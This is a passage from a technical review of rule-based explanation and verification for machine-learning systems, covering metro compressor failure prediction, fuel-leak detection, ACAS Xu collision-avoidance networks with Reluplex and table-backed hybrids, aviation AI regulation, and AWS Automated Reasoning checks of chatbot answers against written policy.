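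In the position paper *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*, Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2023), including several of the Porto researchers, admit that there is no consensus on which explanations are relevant in maintenance. A technician may want to know which component is at fault, how serious the fault is, what caused it or which repair to choose. The Porto rules mainly address which component is at fault.

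### Counting false alarms

The group did count false alarms on a second data set, MetroPT2, which runs from late April to late July 2022 and contains an air leak on 4 June and an oil leak that began on 11 July. *Online Anomaly Explanation* (Ribeiro, Gama and colleagues, 2024), a seminar talk, compared three autoencoders trained on the first month and tested on the other two. The benchmark was the low-pressure signal, a warning in the driver's cab that comes on when the pressure falls below 7 bar. The system should raise its alarm at least two hours before that signal.

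| Autoencoder | Failures detected | False alarms | Early enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, which processes readings in sequence and was also used in the 2024 paper | 2 of 2 | 0 | not for the air leak |
| Temporal convolutional network | 2 of 2 | 2 | both detected early |
| WAE-GAN, trained against a second network | 2 of 2 | 0 | yes, for both |

They also replaced compressor cycles with fixed 30-minute blocks, because an air leak may keep the compressor running until the train stops, so that the cycle ends too late for a warning. The WAE-GAN comes from *Predictive Maintenance, Adversarial Autoencoders and Explainability* (Silva, Veloso and Gama, 2023), which added a rule layer to it for rare events. The model met the company's requirements, but it was tested on only two failures, too few to estimate how often it would miss one.

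### One sensor is enough

Jakobs, Veloso and Gama (2025) argue in *Interpretable Rules for Online Failure Prediction* that the earlier rules, including their own group's, are too complicated for two reasons. The rules describe single seconds, which is too fine a scale to show a general pattern, and they predict the exact reconstruction error when a yes-or-no answer would be enough. The first objection doesn't apply to the rules in the table above, which describe whole compressor cycles, but the second does.

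Their own system also starts with an autoencoder, which checks the last 30 minutes of data every five minutes and marks them as abnormal (1) or normal (0). A filter turns these marks into a smoothed value:

new value = old value + 0.15 × (mark − old value)

Starting from 0, five abnormal marks in a row raise the value to 0.15, 0.28, 0.39, 0.48 and then 0.56. The alarm goes off above 0.5, so it sounds at the fifth mark, 20 minutes after the first. On MetroPT2, the system detected the air leak 2 hours and 43 minutes before the low-pressure signal and the oil leak more than two days before the signal, with no false alarms.

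For the explanation, Jakobs and colleagues summarize each half hour by the minimum, maximum, mean and variance of every sensor. Decision trees then separate the half hours leading to the alarm from the earlier normal ones. The resulting rules are very short:

- Air leak: IF the highest air flow is above 16.05 m³/h THEN failure.
- Oil leak: IF the highest air flow is above 16.18 m³/h THEN failure.
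- Both failures together: IF the highest air flow is above 9.58 m³/h THEN failure.

The last rule covers every failure window in the test data and raises no false alarms. A fixed threshold on one sensor could therefore have replaced the autoencoder on this data set, which supports Rudin's advice to try the simple model first. A perfect score on MetroPT2 is also less impressive than it seems, and Jakobs and colleagues recommend removing the flow meter from the data in future studies.

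Many of the company's trains could not use such a rule because the flow meter it needs is expensive. Without the meter, the trees used an oil temperature above 72.16 °C to identify the air leak, and a compressor pressure above 10.61 bar was practically enough to identify the oil leak. But these thresholds come from one example of each failure. Jakobs and colleagues point out that a threshold of 9.59 would have worked as well as 9.58, so the number should not be read as the point at which something breaks.

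The shorter rules are also less useful to a mechanic. Nearly the same rule about air flow explains both an air leak and an oil leak, so it can justify taking the train out of service but doesn't show which part to replace. The 2024 rule about H1 was more useful for locating the fault, although it predicted the alarm less well.

On a third data set, MetroPT3, which has no flow meter, first experiments with the autoencoder produced many false alarms.

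### Explanations in sentences

*An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance* (García-Méndez, de Arriba-Pérez and colleagues, 2025) explains failure warnings in ordinary language, which the 2024 system did not. It applies an adaptive random forest, a set of 50 decision trees that vote and keep learning as data arrive, to the first MetroPT data. The forest classifies each moment as normal or as one of the three failures. A template then produces a text that lists abnormal sensor patterns, such as a dryer pressure that has been changing for more than 30 minutes, and names the failure, such as an air leak in the air dryer.

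The forest was 99.62% accurate, but the test was easy. The test used only the days around the failures, and the forest learned the correct answer for each moment immediately after predicting it. In operation, the correct answer is known only once a mechanic has looked at the train. Failures last for hours, so a program that repeated the previous correct answer would be more than 99.9% accurate, making about six errors in some 12,000 samples, at the start and end of each failure.

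A more basic problem is that the explanations may name the wrong air leak. García-Méndez and colleagues list the February failure as a leak in the air dryer and the March failure as a leak in the pipe. Veloso and colleagues list them the other way round, and mention that the February maintenance report has a picture of the burst pipe. If Veloso and colleagues are right, the forest learned the wrong name for each leak, and even a clear explanation would send the mechanic to the dryer when a pipe had burst. The explanations also list only features whose values were above a threshold in the trees, so they leave out low pressure, the obvious sign of a leak.

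### HyPredictor: rules that overrule the model

In the systems so far, the rules have no influence on the alarm. Almeida, Pereira and Gonçalves (2024), in *HyPredictor*, use them to change it. They worked with Porto readings from February to August 2020, apparently the same data as MetroPT3, and labelled them using the company's failure reports, counting the two hours before each failure as failure too. Six learned models predict failure or no failure, and then three rules correct the prediction:

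- IF the model predicts no failure AND the median oil temperature is above 83 °C THEN failure.
- IF the model predicts failure AND the median oil temperature is below 67.25 °C THEN no failure.
- IF the model predicts no failure AND the median oil temperature is above 75.65 °C AND the median differential pressure is above −0.02 bar THEN failure.

The table shows three of the six models. Recall is the share of failure readings that a model found, and F1 combines it with precision: F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

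| Model | Precision: before → after rules | Recall: before → after | F1: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 50.2% → 95.3% | 90.7% → 91.0% | 64.7% → 93.1% |
| Gradient boosting | 88.2% → 88.3% | 91.0% → 92.2% | 89.6% → 90.2% |
| XGBoost | 88.3% → 89.0% | 92.0% → 92.0% | 90.1% → 90.5% |

The 28-point F1 gain that Almeida and colleagues highlight applies only to the random forest, which had been raising as many false alarms as correct ones. The other five models gained at most 1.5 points. Only the second rule can cancel an alarm, so it must account for nearly all of the random forest's gain. Almeida and colleagues chose gradient boosting for its recall, although the corrected random forest found almost as many failure readings and raised fewer than half as many false alarms.

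They say the rules come from expertise and experience, but don't explain how they chose limits as exact as 67.25 °C. If anyone tuned these limits on the test period, the reported gains are too optimistic.

When a rule overrides the model, the rule fully explains the change. Otherwise, the system uses LIME, which estimates how much each input contributed to a single prediction. Engineers can use the interface to add their own rules and report failures, which triggers retraining. Almeida and colleagues tested the interface by sending it data, but did not test it with maintenance staff.

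### EXFLD: a second model for the wording

Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, and operators look for leaks by comparing the amount of fuel that should be in each tank with the gauge reading. Established methods often need a month of records. In *An effective approach for early fuel leakage detection with enhanced explainability*, Chu, Chik and colleagues (2025) present EXFLD, which checks the data as they arrive. They worry that staff who get too many false alarms stop responding to real ones, so they want to give staff a way to check each alarm.

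Like the Porto system, EXFLD has one part that detects and another that explains. The detector is a Temporal Fusion Transformer, a deep network that forecasts the discrepancy between expected and measured fuel, taking into account influences such as the tank's temperature. It raises an alarm when the actual discrepancy is too far from the forecast. The second part, ANFIS, then compares recent data with earlier data using fuzzy rules, which replace sharp limits with words that apply to a degree. To use invented figures, a daily loss of 30 litres might count as "high" to a degree of 0.7 and as "medium" to a degree of 0.3, and a rule might read IF the loss was low before AND is high now THEN leak. Chu and colleagues constrain the training so that the words stay distinct and cover the whole range of values, since "medium" and "high" would explain little if they meant almost the same thing.

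EXFLD reached an F2 score of 0.7969 on data from 167 tanks in Australia with simulated leaks, and outperformed the methods Chu and colleagues compared it with. F2 resembles F1 but gives missed leaks more weight than false alarms.

AMRules at least learns from the autoencoder's error, whereas the explaining part of EXFLD describes how the tank's data changed. EXFLD's text can therefore describe a leak correctly without giving the reason for the alarm. That may be good enough for someone deciding whether to dig up a tank, and an independent second opinion can even be an advantage. But if the detector reacts to a faulty gauge, the text may not reveal it.

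## Aircraft collision avoidance with a neural network and a verified backup

Staff can inspect a fuel tank before acting on an EXFLD alarm, but an aircraft collision-avoidance system gives new advice every second, which leaves no time to question it. Engineers therefore have to establish beforehand that the advice is right. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has become the usual test case for such checks on neural networks. The system uses a very large lookup table, and the networks that could replace the table are research prototypes.

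### A table of 600 million scores

ACAS Xu chooses among five instructions, called advisories. "Clear of conflict" means the aircraft can carry on. "Weak left" and "weak right" mean a turn at 1.5 degrees per second, while "strong left" and "strong right" mean a turn at 3 degrees per second. The choice depends on seven quantities: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

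The designers worked out the advice in advance. They modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to new situations with known probabilities, and calculated a score for every advisory in every situation. The scores are a trade-off between the risk of a collision and the nuisance of needless alerts, and they are stored in a table. In flight, the program finds the table entry closest to the measured situation and picks the advisory with the best score. The table is an extreme form of rule-based system, with one rule for each situation. A person can read any single entry, but there are too many to read them all.

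The full table of scores takes up hundreds of gigabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) starts from a reduced version with five scores for each of 120 million situations. These 600 million numbers still take up more than 2 GB. Older avionics computers need a version smaller than about 120 MB, and certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive.

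### Compressing the table into 45 networks

Julian and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the table's scores. This is the reverse of rule extraction, since a black box is fitted to a table of rules. The network has six hidden layers and about 600,000 weights, which take 2.4 MB, roughly a thousandth of the table's size. Its advisory differed from the table's in 2.02% of the situations, compared with more than 6% for decision trees of up to 100 MB.

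The network can estimate the table's scores closely and still recommend the wrong advisory, because the best two advisories often score almost the same. Suppose the table gives weak left 10.0 and strong left 9.8, and the network estimates 9.8 and 9.9. The network then recommends strong left instead of weak left. When the table advised a turn, a network trained with an ordinary penalty gave the same advisory only 72–74% of the time. Julian and colleagues then penalized the network more heavily for underrating the best advisory or overrating the others, and the figure rose to 90–94%.

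The single network took 50 times as long as a table lookup. Replacing it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation and five possible previous advisories, made the system slightly faster than the table, because only one network runs at a time. The 45 networks together take up about as much memory as the single network.

While an alert is active, the table lowers the score of "clear of conflict" if the two aircraft are on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. This creates a sudden jump in the scores, which networks approximate poorly. Julian and colleagues got better results by removing the penalty from the training data and adding it back with a formula after the network had run.

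In 10 million simulated encounters, the table led to 1.472 near-collisions per 10,000. The first array of networks was clearly worse, at 1.846. Moving the penalty into a formula lowered the rate to 1.564, and a further correction to the training lowered it to 1.451. That is close enough to the table's rate that chance could explain the difference. The networks reversed the direction of their advice a little more often than the table did.

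### A safety property written as a rule

Simulations can't show that a network never gives dangerous advice, because there are always situations that nobody simulated. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to prove such statements for an array of 45 networks of this kind, each with 300 ReLU units. They wrote down ten properties that the networks should have. This is the third:

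- IF the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away AND within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead AND flying in almost exactly the opposite direction AND the own speed is at least 980 feet per second AND the intruder's speed is at least 960 feet per second THEN the advisory is not "clear of conflict".

The rule has the same form as the rules that engineers extract from networks, but it specifies what the network should do. It covers every value within these ranges, including those between the table's entries. It is also a very weak requirement, because at these speeds the aircraft would meet in less than a second. A network that broke the rule would be useless, but one that follows it may still give poor advice ten seconds earlier.

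### How Reluplex searches for a counterexample

Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues built, tries to find an input that satisfies the IF part and violates the THEN part. If it finds one, the property is false, and the engineers have a concrete situation to study. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property.

With 300 units, there are too many on/off patterns to try them all. Reluplex is based on the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities, which can't handle ReLU units by itself. Reluplex treats each unit's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows their values to be inconsistent with each other.

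A tiny invented network shows how this works. Its only input is the distance d, in thousands of feet. Unit A outputs d − 1, unit B outputs 3 − d, and each outputs 0 instead if its result is negative. The score is A + B. The property to prove is IF d is between 0 and 2 THEN the score is at most 3.5, so Reluplex looks for a score above 3.5:

1. It works out the possible ranges. The input of B lies between 1 and 3, so B is always on. The input of A lies between −1 and 1, so A may be on or off, and its output lies between 0 and 1.
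2. It tries d = 0, with B at 3 and A at 1. The score is 4, which would violate the property. But the input of A is −1, so its output should be 0.
3. It tries to repair the contradiction. Setting A's output to 0 lowers the score to 3. Raising A's input to 1 instead makes d equal to 2 and the score 2. Neither is above 3.5.
4. It splits the problem in two. If A is off, the score is 3 − d, which is at most 3. If A is on, the score is (d − 1) + (3 − d) = 2. No input gives a score above 3.5, so the property holds.

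Step 1 settled unit B without splitting, and Reluplex saves most of its time by settling units this way. Katz and colleagues let it split on a unit only after five repairs. They often found that splitting on about 10% of the units settled the rest.

### Ten properties, ten days of computing

As a first test, Katz and colleagues posed eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours for each. Reluplex answered all eight, none in more than 93 seconds. The best of the five general-purpose solvers answered three. They then turned to the ten properties:

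| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 109.6 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23.0 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, flying the same way: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved | 3.5 |
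| 5. Intruder close, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50.1 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | unfinished | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | refuted | 11.1 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 27.7 |
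| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

The finished runs took about ten days in total. Property 7 covers every distance, angle and speed that the network accepts, and Reluplex could not prove or disprove it even for a single network.

For property 8, Reluplex found a situation in which the network contradicted the table, and Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network. For property 2, they decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so after a turn they may keep advising a turn even though the intruder is far away. Property 2 was too strict, which shows that the usefulness of a proof depends on the property chosen.

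Reluplex calculated with rounded numbers. Katz and colleagues checked and limited the rounding errors but left a strict guarantee to future work.

Most situations fall outside the ten properties. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the networks with the tables entry by entry. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of the situations where the tables' output is "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those where it is a turn. As with the credit-card rules, high overall fidelity hid failures on the output that matters most. Some of the disagreement may arise because the study used tables with about 450 million entries, while the networks probably learned from a smaller, earlier version.

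### Letting the table answer where the network fails

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, took the table itself as the specification. Instead of proving a few properties, they checked everywhere within their test case whether the network agrees with the table:

1. Divide the possible situations into boxes whose corners are neighbouring table entries.
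2. For each box, note which advisories the table gives at the corners.
3. Try to prove that the network can't give any other advisory anywhere in the box.
4. Put every box without a proof on a list, together with its table entries.

If the table gives "weak left" at some corners of a box and "strong left" at the others, the network may output either. If the network might output "clear of conflict" anywhere in that box, the box goes on the list.

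For step 3, the team first used DeepPoly, a fast program that calculates a range guaranteed to contain all the network's outputs. The range is often too wide, so DeepPoly can confirm agreement but not disagreement. The team then ran Reluplex and a similar exact solver, Planet, on the boxes DeepPoly left undecided. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes for a set of networks, and the exact solvers took another 48 to 63 hours.

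In flight, two rules decide which part answers:

- IF the situation lies in a box on the list THEN use the table's advisory.
- ELSE use the network's advisory.

Estimates of the hybrid's memory use vary widely. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report from the 2021 study that one design needed 122 MB for the networks and 162 kB for the part of the table it kept, while another needed 218 MB and 39 kB. These totals are 3% to 5% of the size of a 4 GB table. But a network with six hidden layers of 50 units has about 13,300 weights, which take 53 kB, so 45 of them should need only 2.4 MB. Pagetti (2023), who worked on the hybrid, gives a similar figure of 3 MB for the networks in a slide presentation. Boniol and colleagues, citing another source, give 65 MB or more for each of the five previous advisories.

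The kept part of the table is small partly because the test covered a limited range of conditions. Damour and colleagues fixed the speeds of the two aircraft at 438 and 414 feet per second and the time until loss of vertical separation at zero, which left 304,000 boxes. Varying the speeds would give about 37 million. They argue that these speeds are the worst case most of the time, so other speeds may sometimes be worse.

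### A checked boundary in place of an explanation

Nobody needs to know why the network prefers a left turn. A reviewer approving the system can examine the table, the list of boxes and the proofs without interpreting any hidden units. The rule shown beside a disputed dental bill at Allianz could misstate why the program had chosen an answer. The aircraft hybrid avoids this error because it doesn't explain the network's choices. It specifies where the network may be used and what advice it can give there.

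The guarantee covers only the hybrid's agreement with its reference table, so if the table is wrong, the hybrid is too. An investigator who asks why the aircraft turned left can establish which part of the hybrid chose the turn and what the table lists, but the only reason in the table is that one score was better than another. Julian and colleagues found simulated encounters in which their networks avoided a near-collision that the table did not, because a network's output varies smoothly between table entries. The more strictly a hybrid holds the network to the table, the less of this advantage it keeps.

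### Is the network still needed?

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built hybrids for two simplified, publicly available systems, one for turning and one for climbing or descending. They checked the networks at every table entry instead of proving anything about boxes, and rounded each measured situation to the nearest entry. This guarantees that the hybrids agree completely with the table, but only for the rounded situations.

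| System | Network agrees with table | Networks | Kept table entries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| Climbing or descending | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues stress that the design works with any network. A less accurate network only makes the list of exceptions longer, which takes more memory but does not reduce safety.

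Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB or more that ACAS X needs as a table, and report savings of almost three orders of magnitude for turning and slightly more than one for climbing. This comparison overstates the savings, because the simplified systems cover far fewer situations than the real one. The turning system has 2.15 million table entries and the climbing system 36.5 million. Since the hybrids output only an advisory, a plain list with one byte per entry would take about 2 MiB for turning and 35 MiB for climbing, less than the corresponding hybrid in each case. Christensen and colleagues estimate that storing the exceptions more compactly would shrink the climbing hybrid to about 20 MiB, only modestly smaller than the list.

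Boniol and colleagues compressed the real table without a neural network. They used binary decision diagrams, in which every question has a yes-or-no answer. These are similar to the diagrams that Mues and colleagues had compared with decision tables for loan officers. Neighbouring situations mostly get the same advisory, so the branches can share much of their structure. Each of the five tables shrank from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB and still gave exactly the same advisories. On a small embedded board, a decision took 7 microseconds on average, compared with 514 for the networks.

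Software can also check a property directly on the diagram. Boniol and colleagues tested the ten properties on the tables and found that four of them fail for some previous advisories. They conclude that properties proved for the networks don't hold for the reference, but I would not rely on that conclusion.

 

Properties 1 and 2 concern scores, which the diagrams don't store. Properties 5 and 7 fail only when the previous advisory is one that Katz and colleagues had left out of those properties.

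The diagrams' main drawback is that they store only the winning advisory, not the scores. When several intruders are near, ACAS Xu combines the scores for each of them, so the diagrams can't replace the table, but a network trained on the scores can. For a single intruder, the result supports Rudin's advice to look for an interpretable model before using a black box.

### Why few other systems can copy this

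The method depends on listing every situation, which is possible only with a handful of inputs. A vibration recording from one of KSB's pumps has 2,400 readings. Even if each reading could take only two values, there would be far more combinations than any computer could go through, and camera images have even more.

This approach also depends on a trusted table of correct answers. Aviation already had one, so the network only had to compress it. KSB and Metro do Porto turned to learned models because nobody could write such a table. They could still prove that a model behaves correctly in some cases, for example that the pump always stops below 0.75 bar, but they have no reference for the other cases.

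Finally, the proofs need more computation as networks grow. Christensen and colleagues write that the computation Reluplex needs rises exponentially with the size of the network, and cite a 2023 comparison of tools for collision avoidance in which none was both exact and scalable. Researchers are still extending the methods. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies the approach to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (2025) proves that a vehicle steered by a network stays safe for an unlimited time, even if bounded errors disturb the network. This is a stronger result than proving a property of single outputs. Its test cases come from cars and aircraft. But a US research report from June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, still finds uncertainty about how to certify such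 systems with confidence.

### What safety rules ask for in December 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began publishing guidance on machine learning before it had binding rules. In Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024, EASA asks developers for measurable limits on how far a model's performance can drop on new inputs, and for tests of the model against its requirements. It acknowledges that the theoretical limits are usually too loose for large networks. Christensen and colleagues argue that their hybrid meets the demand for measurable limits without any theory, because they checked every entry. Their argument holds for the rounded situations.

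In June 2026 EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. Comments closed on 12 August. A separate proposal from November 2025 sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that evidence should match the risk and the degree of reliance on the system, and that explanations should suit the context. It also says that AI tools may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their outputs.

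The industry standard for developing and certifying aircraft equipment that uses machine learning is late. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE has worked on it since 2019, under the name ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, the target was June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The page of EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European half of the committee, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting material to follow in June 2027. A manufacturer that wants to certify a hybrid today therefore has to base its case on drafts.

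Outside aviation, ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, gives guidance on AI in safety functions but sets no requirements. It distinguishes AI technology that can meet existing safety standards as it is, technology that needs additional measures, and technology for which no known measures are enough. The measures it discusses include the two ideas behind the aircraft hybrid, a conventional backup and a supervising function that keeps the system within safe limits.

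The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, so manufacturers can't declare them compliant based only on their own assessment. Lawyers could dispute whether this wording covers a network whose weights no longer change after training.

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will take effect later than planned. The Council gave its final approval to the changes in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses now have until 2 December 2027, and high-risk systems built into regulated products have until August 2028. The listed uses, which include credit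 scoring of individuals, are still subject to the same duties, such as risk management, control of the training data and human oversight. The Act as passed in 2024 also entitles people to an explanation of the main elements of certain decisions based on such systems, so a lender will need reasons that an applicant can understand, and proof that a network agrees with a table would not provide them.

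## Checking a language model's answers against written policy

The aircraft hybrid relies on a table that lists the right advice for every situation. A company whose chatbot answers questions about refunds or parental leave has only a written policy. According to *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026), the usual way to make a language model follow a policy is to put the text into its prompt. The model can still get the answer wrong, and an airline whose chatbot promises refunds the airline doesn't owe may face legal claims.

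Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, sells Automated Reasoning checks, which compare a chatbot's answers with written policy and became generally available in August 2025. Language models translate both the policy and the answer into formal logic. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once, then compares the two. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, and An, Bayless and colleagues published a revised version under the same title.

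### From a document to rules

The system works in two stages, the first of which happens once per policy:

1. A program splits the document into passages. For each passage, a language model writes variables, such as years of service, and rules that connect them. If the output is malformed, the model gets the error message and tries again.
2. The program merges variables that different passages describe in different words, then pools the rules.
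3. People can review the result. They can read the rules in IF-THEN form, which fixed templates produce so that no language model can distort the wording. A separate program flags contradictory rules and unused variables.

The second stage runs for every answer:

4. Three language models independently translate the question and answer into premises (the facts of the case) and a claim. By default, the check continues only if all three translations agree.
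5. The solver tests the claim against the rules.

Reviewing the rules can take a lot of work. An and colleagues ran the first two steps on a 274-page document and got 1,467 rules with 1,968 variables. To help reviewers, the solver generates scenarios that the rules allow, such as an employee who gets leave after eight months. According to AWS, reviewers mark each scenario as realistic or not, starting with those most likely to be wrong.

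### A leave policy with two rules

Suppose a company's policy is that full-time employees can take parental leave after a year of service, and that nobody can take it sooner. This becomes two rules:

- IF the employee works full time AND has at least 1 year of service THEN eligible.
- IF the employee has less than 1 year of service THEN not eligible.

A full-time employee who started eight months ago asks about leave, and the chatbot replies that she can take it because she works full time. The premises are "full time" and "0.67 years of service", and the claim is "eligible". The solver assumes that the rules, the premises and the claim are all true. The second rule makes her ineligible, which contradicts the claim, so the result is "invalid". The system returns this result and the second rule, and the chatbot can use them to correct its answer.

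To approve a claim, the solver does the opposite. It assumes that the claim is false and looks for a contradiction. If it finds one, the claim must be true. Here are four employees whom the chatbot has told they are eligible:

| Employee | Can the claim be true? | Can it be false? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full time, 8 months | no | yes | invalid |
| Full time, 2 years | yes | no | valid |
| 2 years, working hours not stated | yes | yes | satisfiable |
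| Part time, 2 years | yes | yes | satisfiable |

"Satisfiable" means that the rules and premises don't settle the question. For the third employee, a fact is missing. For the fourth, the policy has a gap, because neither rule covers part-time staff after the first year. The solver returns one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false, which helps show what is missing. Other results mean that the premises contradict the rules, the three translations disagree, or the text is too long or impossible to translate.

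An and colleagues give an example of interacting rules where a solver helps. A park charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax applies to the final expense. Visitors can pay up to half of the fee with credits, which cost $0.60 each and are worth $1, but using credits cuts the discount to 25%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both answered that $35.40 is not enough for a senior, on the grounds that the price without credits is $35.75 and credits reduce the discount. The solver found that 15 credits bring the cost down to $35.34. The smaller discount raises the fee to $38.13 before tax, but the credits pay $15 of it for $9.

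### What the 99% measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99%. In the main test by An and colleagues, the system's accuracy in the ordinary sense was 42.4%. The figure above 99% in their paper is for what they call soundness:

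soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all answers checked)

The test used 377 correct answers to questions about policy documents and 186 faulty ones, most of them made by deleting a condition, reversing a claim or merging contradictory conditions. The system checked each answer three times, using rules that nobody had reviewed. It approved correct answers in 169 of 1,131 checks and faulty ones in 10 of 558. Soundness, the share of all checks that did not approve a faulty answer, was 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%.

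A program that approved 16 faulty answers and nothing else would also have a soundness above 99%. An and colleagues acknowledge that a system can raise its soundness by withholding approval, so they also report recall, the share of correct answers that the system approves, which was only 14.9%. Precision, the share of approved answers that were correct, was 94.4%, so about one approval in 18 was wrong.

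| Method | Soundness | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| The same with a single translation | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Language model as judge, three unanimous votes | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| Language model as judge, one vote with extended reasoning | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
| LINC, an earlier system that also translates text into logic | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% |

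The precision in practice depends on how often the chatbot is right. Suppose it is right 95% of the time and its mistakes resemble those in the test. Out of 1,000 answers, the Amazon system would approve about 142 correct ones and one wrong one. The single judge with extended reasoning would approve about 523 correct ones and four wrong ones. Amazon's system is therefore the better choice only if a wrong approval costs more than about 110 times as much as dealing with an unapproved answer. That could be true for a bank promising interest rates, but probably not for an office chatbot.

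Reviewing the rules improves the results. An and colleagues tested rules for the airline Ryanair's refund policy on 62 answers, before and after people spent several hours revising the rules. After the revision, the system approved 20 of the 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of the 18 faulty ones, down from two. The reviewers had used some of these answers while revising. Because the test included only 18 faulty answers, the true rate at which the system approves such answers could still be as high as 15%.

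The chatbot can also use the solver's feedback to rewrite a rejected answer. On the policies of six companies, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. However, repeated rewriting could also produce wrong answers that the checker approves. The first data set had 14 questions that the source text did not answer. After up to ten rounds, Amazon's system had approved an answer to one of them, the three-vote judge had approved nine, and three other judges based on language models had approved all 14. This comparison is the strongest result for the solver, because companies are likely to have chatbots rewrite rejected answers.

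All these figures come from Amazon's own researchers, and outsiders can't repeat the main test exactly because the modified data set isn't public. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026), an outside assessment, relies on the published figures, including a recall of 15.6%, and warns that many valid answers might be rejected at first or held for human review.

### Where errors get in

The solver's logic is exact, so mistakes mostly come from the rules and premises it receives. The most dangerous mistake is a missing condition. AWS gives the example of an extracted rule, IF the employee works full time THEN eligible, that omits the required year of service. Using this rule, the solver would prove that the chatbot's wrong answer to the employee with eight months of service is valid. A test case for such an employee exposes the error, and a reviewer can add the missing variable and condition.

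Other mistakes are easier to notice. Ryanair's policy first rules out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and later lists exceptions such as being denied boarding. The translation turned both passages into unconditional rules. The two rules contradict each other for a passenger who was denied boarding, so the solver reported that the case was impossible. A person could then fix the rules.

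Using three translators catches mistakes that only one or two of them make, but not a misreading that all three share. Other systems translate the logic back into ordinary language and compare it with the original. *FOL-Proof* (2026) checks the model's translation without using a language model. A fixed program derives the possible meanings of a sentence, and a solver tests whether the translation is equivalent to one of them. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a language model writes rules from sources such as the British Nationality Act and cites a passage for each criterion. A program then checks that each passage exists, though the passage may not support the rule.

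Some policies have no single correct translation. Under Ryanair's policy, passengers "may be entitled" to a refund if their flight is delayed by at least five hours, but it is unclear whether this applies to passengers who flew anyway, and only the airline can settle that. The answer in the park example also depends on interpretation. If the tax applied to the full fee of $38.13 rather than to what the visitor spends, the visit would cost at least $35.75, and the two language models would have been right.

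The third problem is that a case can depend on facts the rules don't cover. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the solver may approve the claim. The solver also takes the user's facts as given, so it can't check whether the employee really has two years of service. The service returns its findings without blocking anything, so the company has to decide what happens to each answer.

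*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) describes a system that reviews confidentiality agreements against a company's negotiating policy. Language models answer small questions about the contract, and formal rules combine the answers into a verdict. This division lets a reviewer see whether an error came from a model misreading a clause or from a faulty rule.

### A proof that a computer accepted

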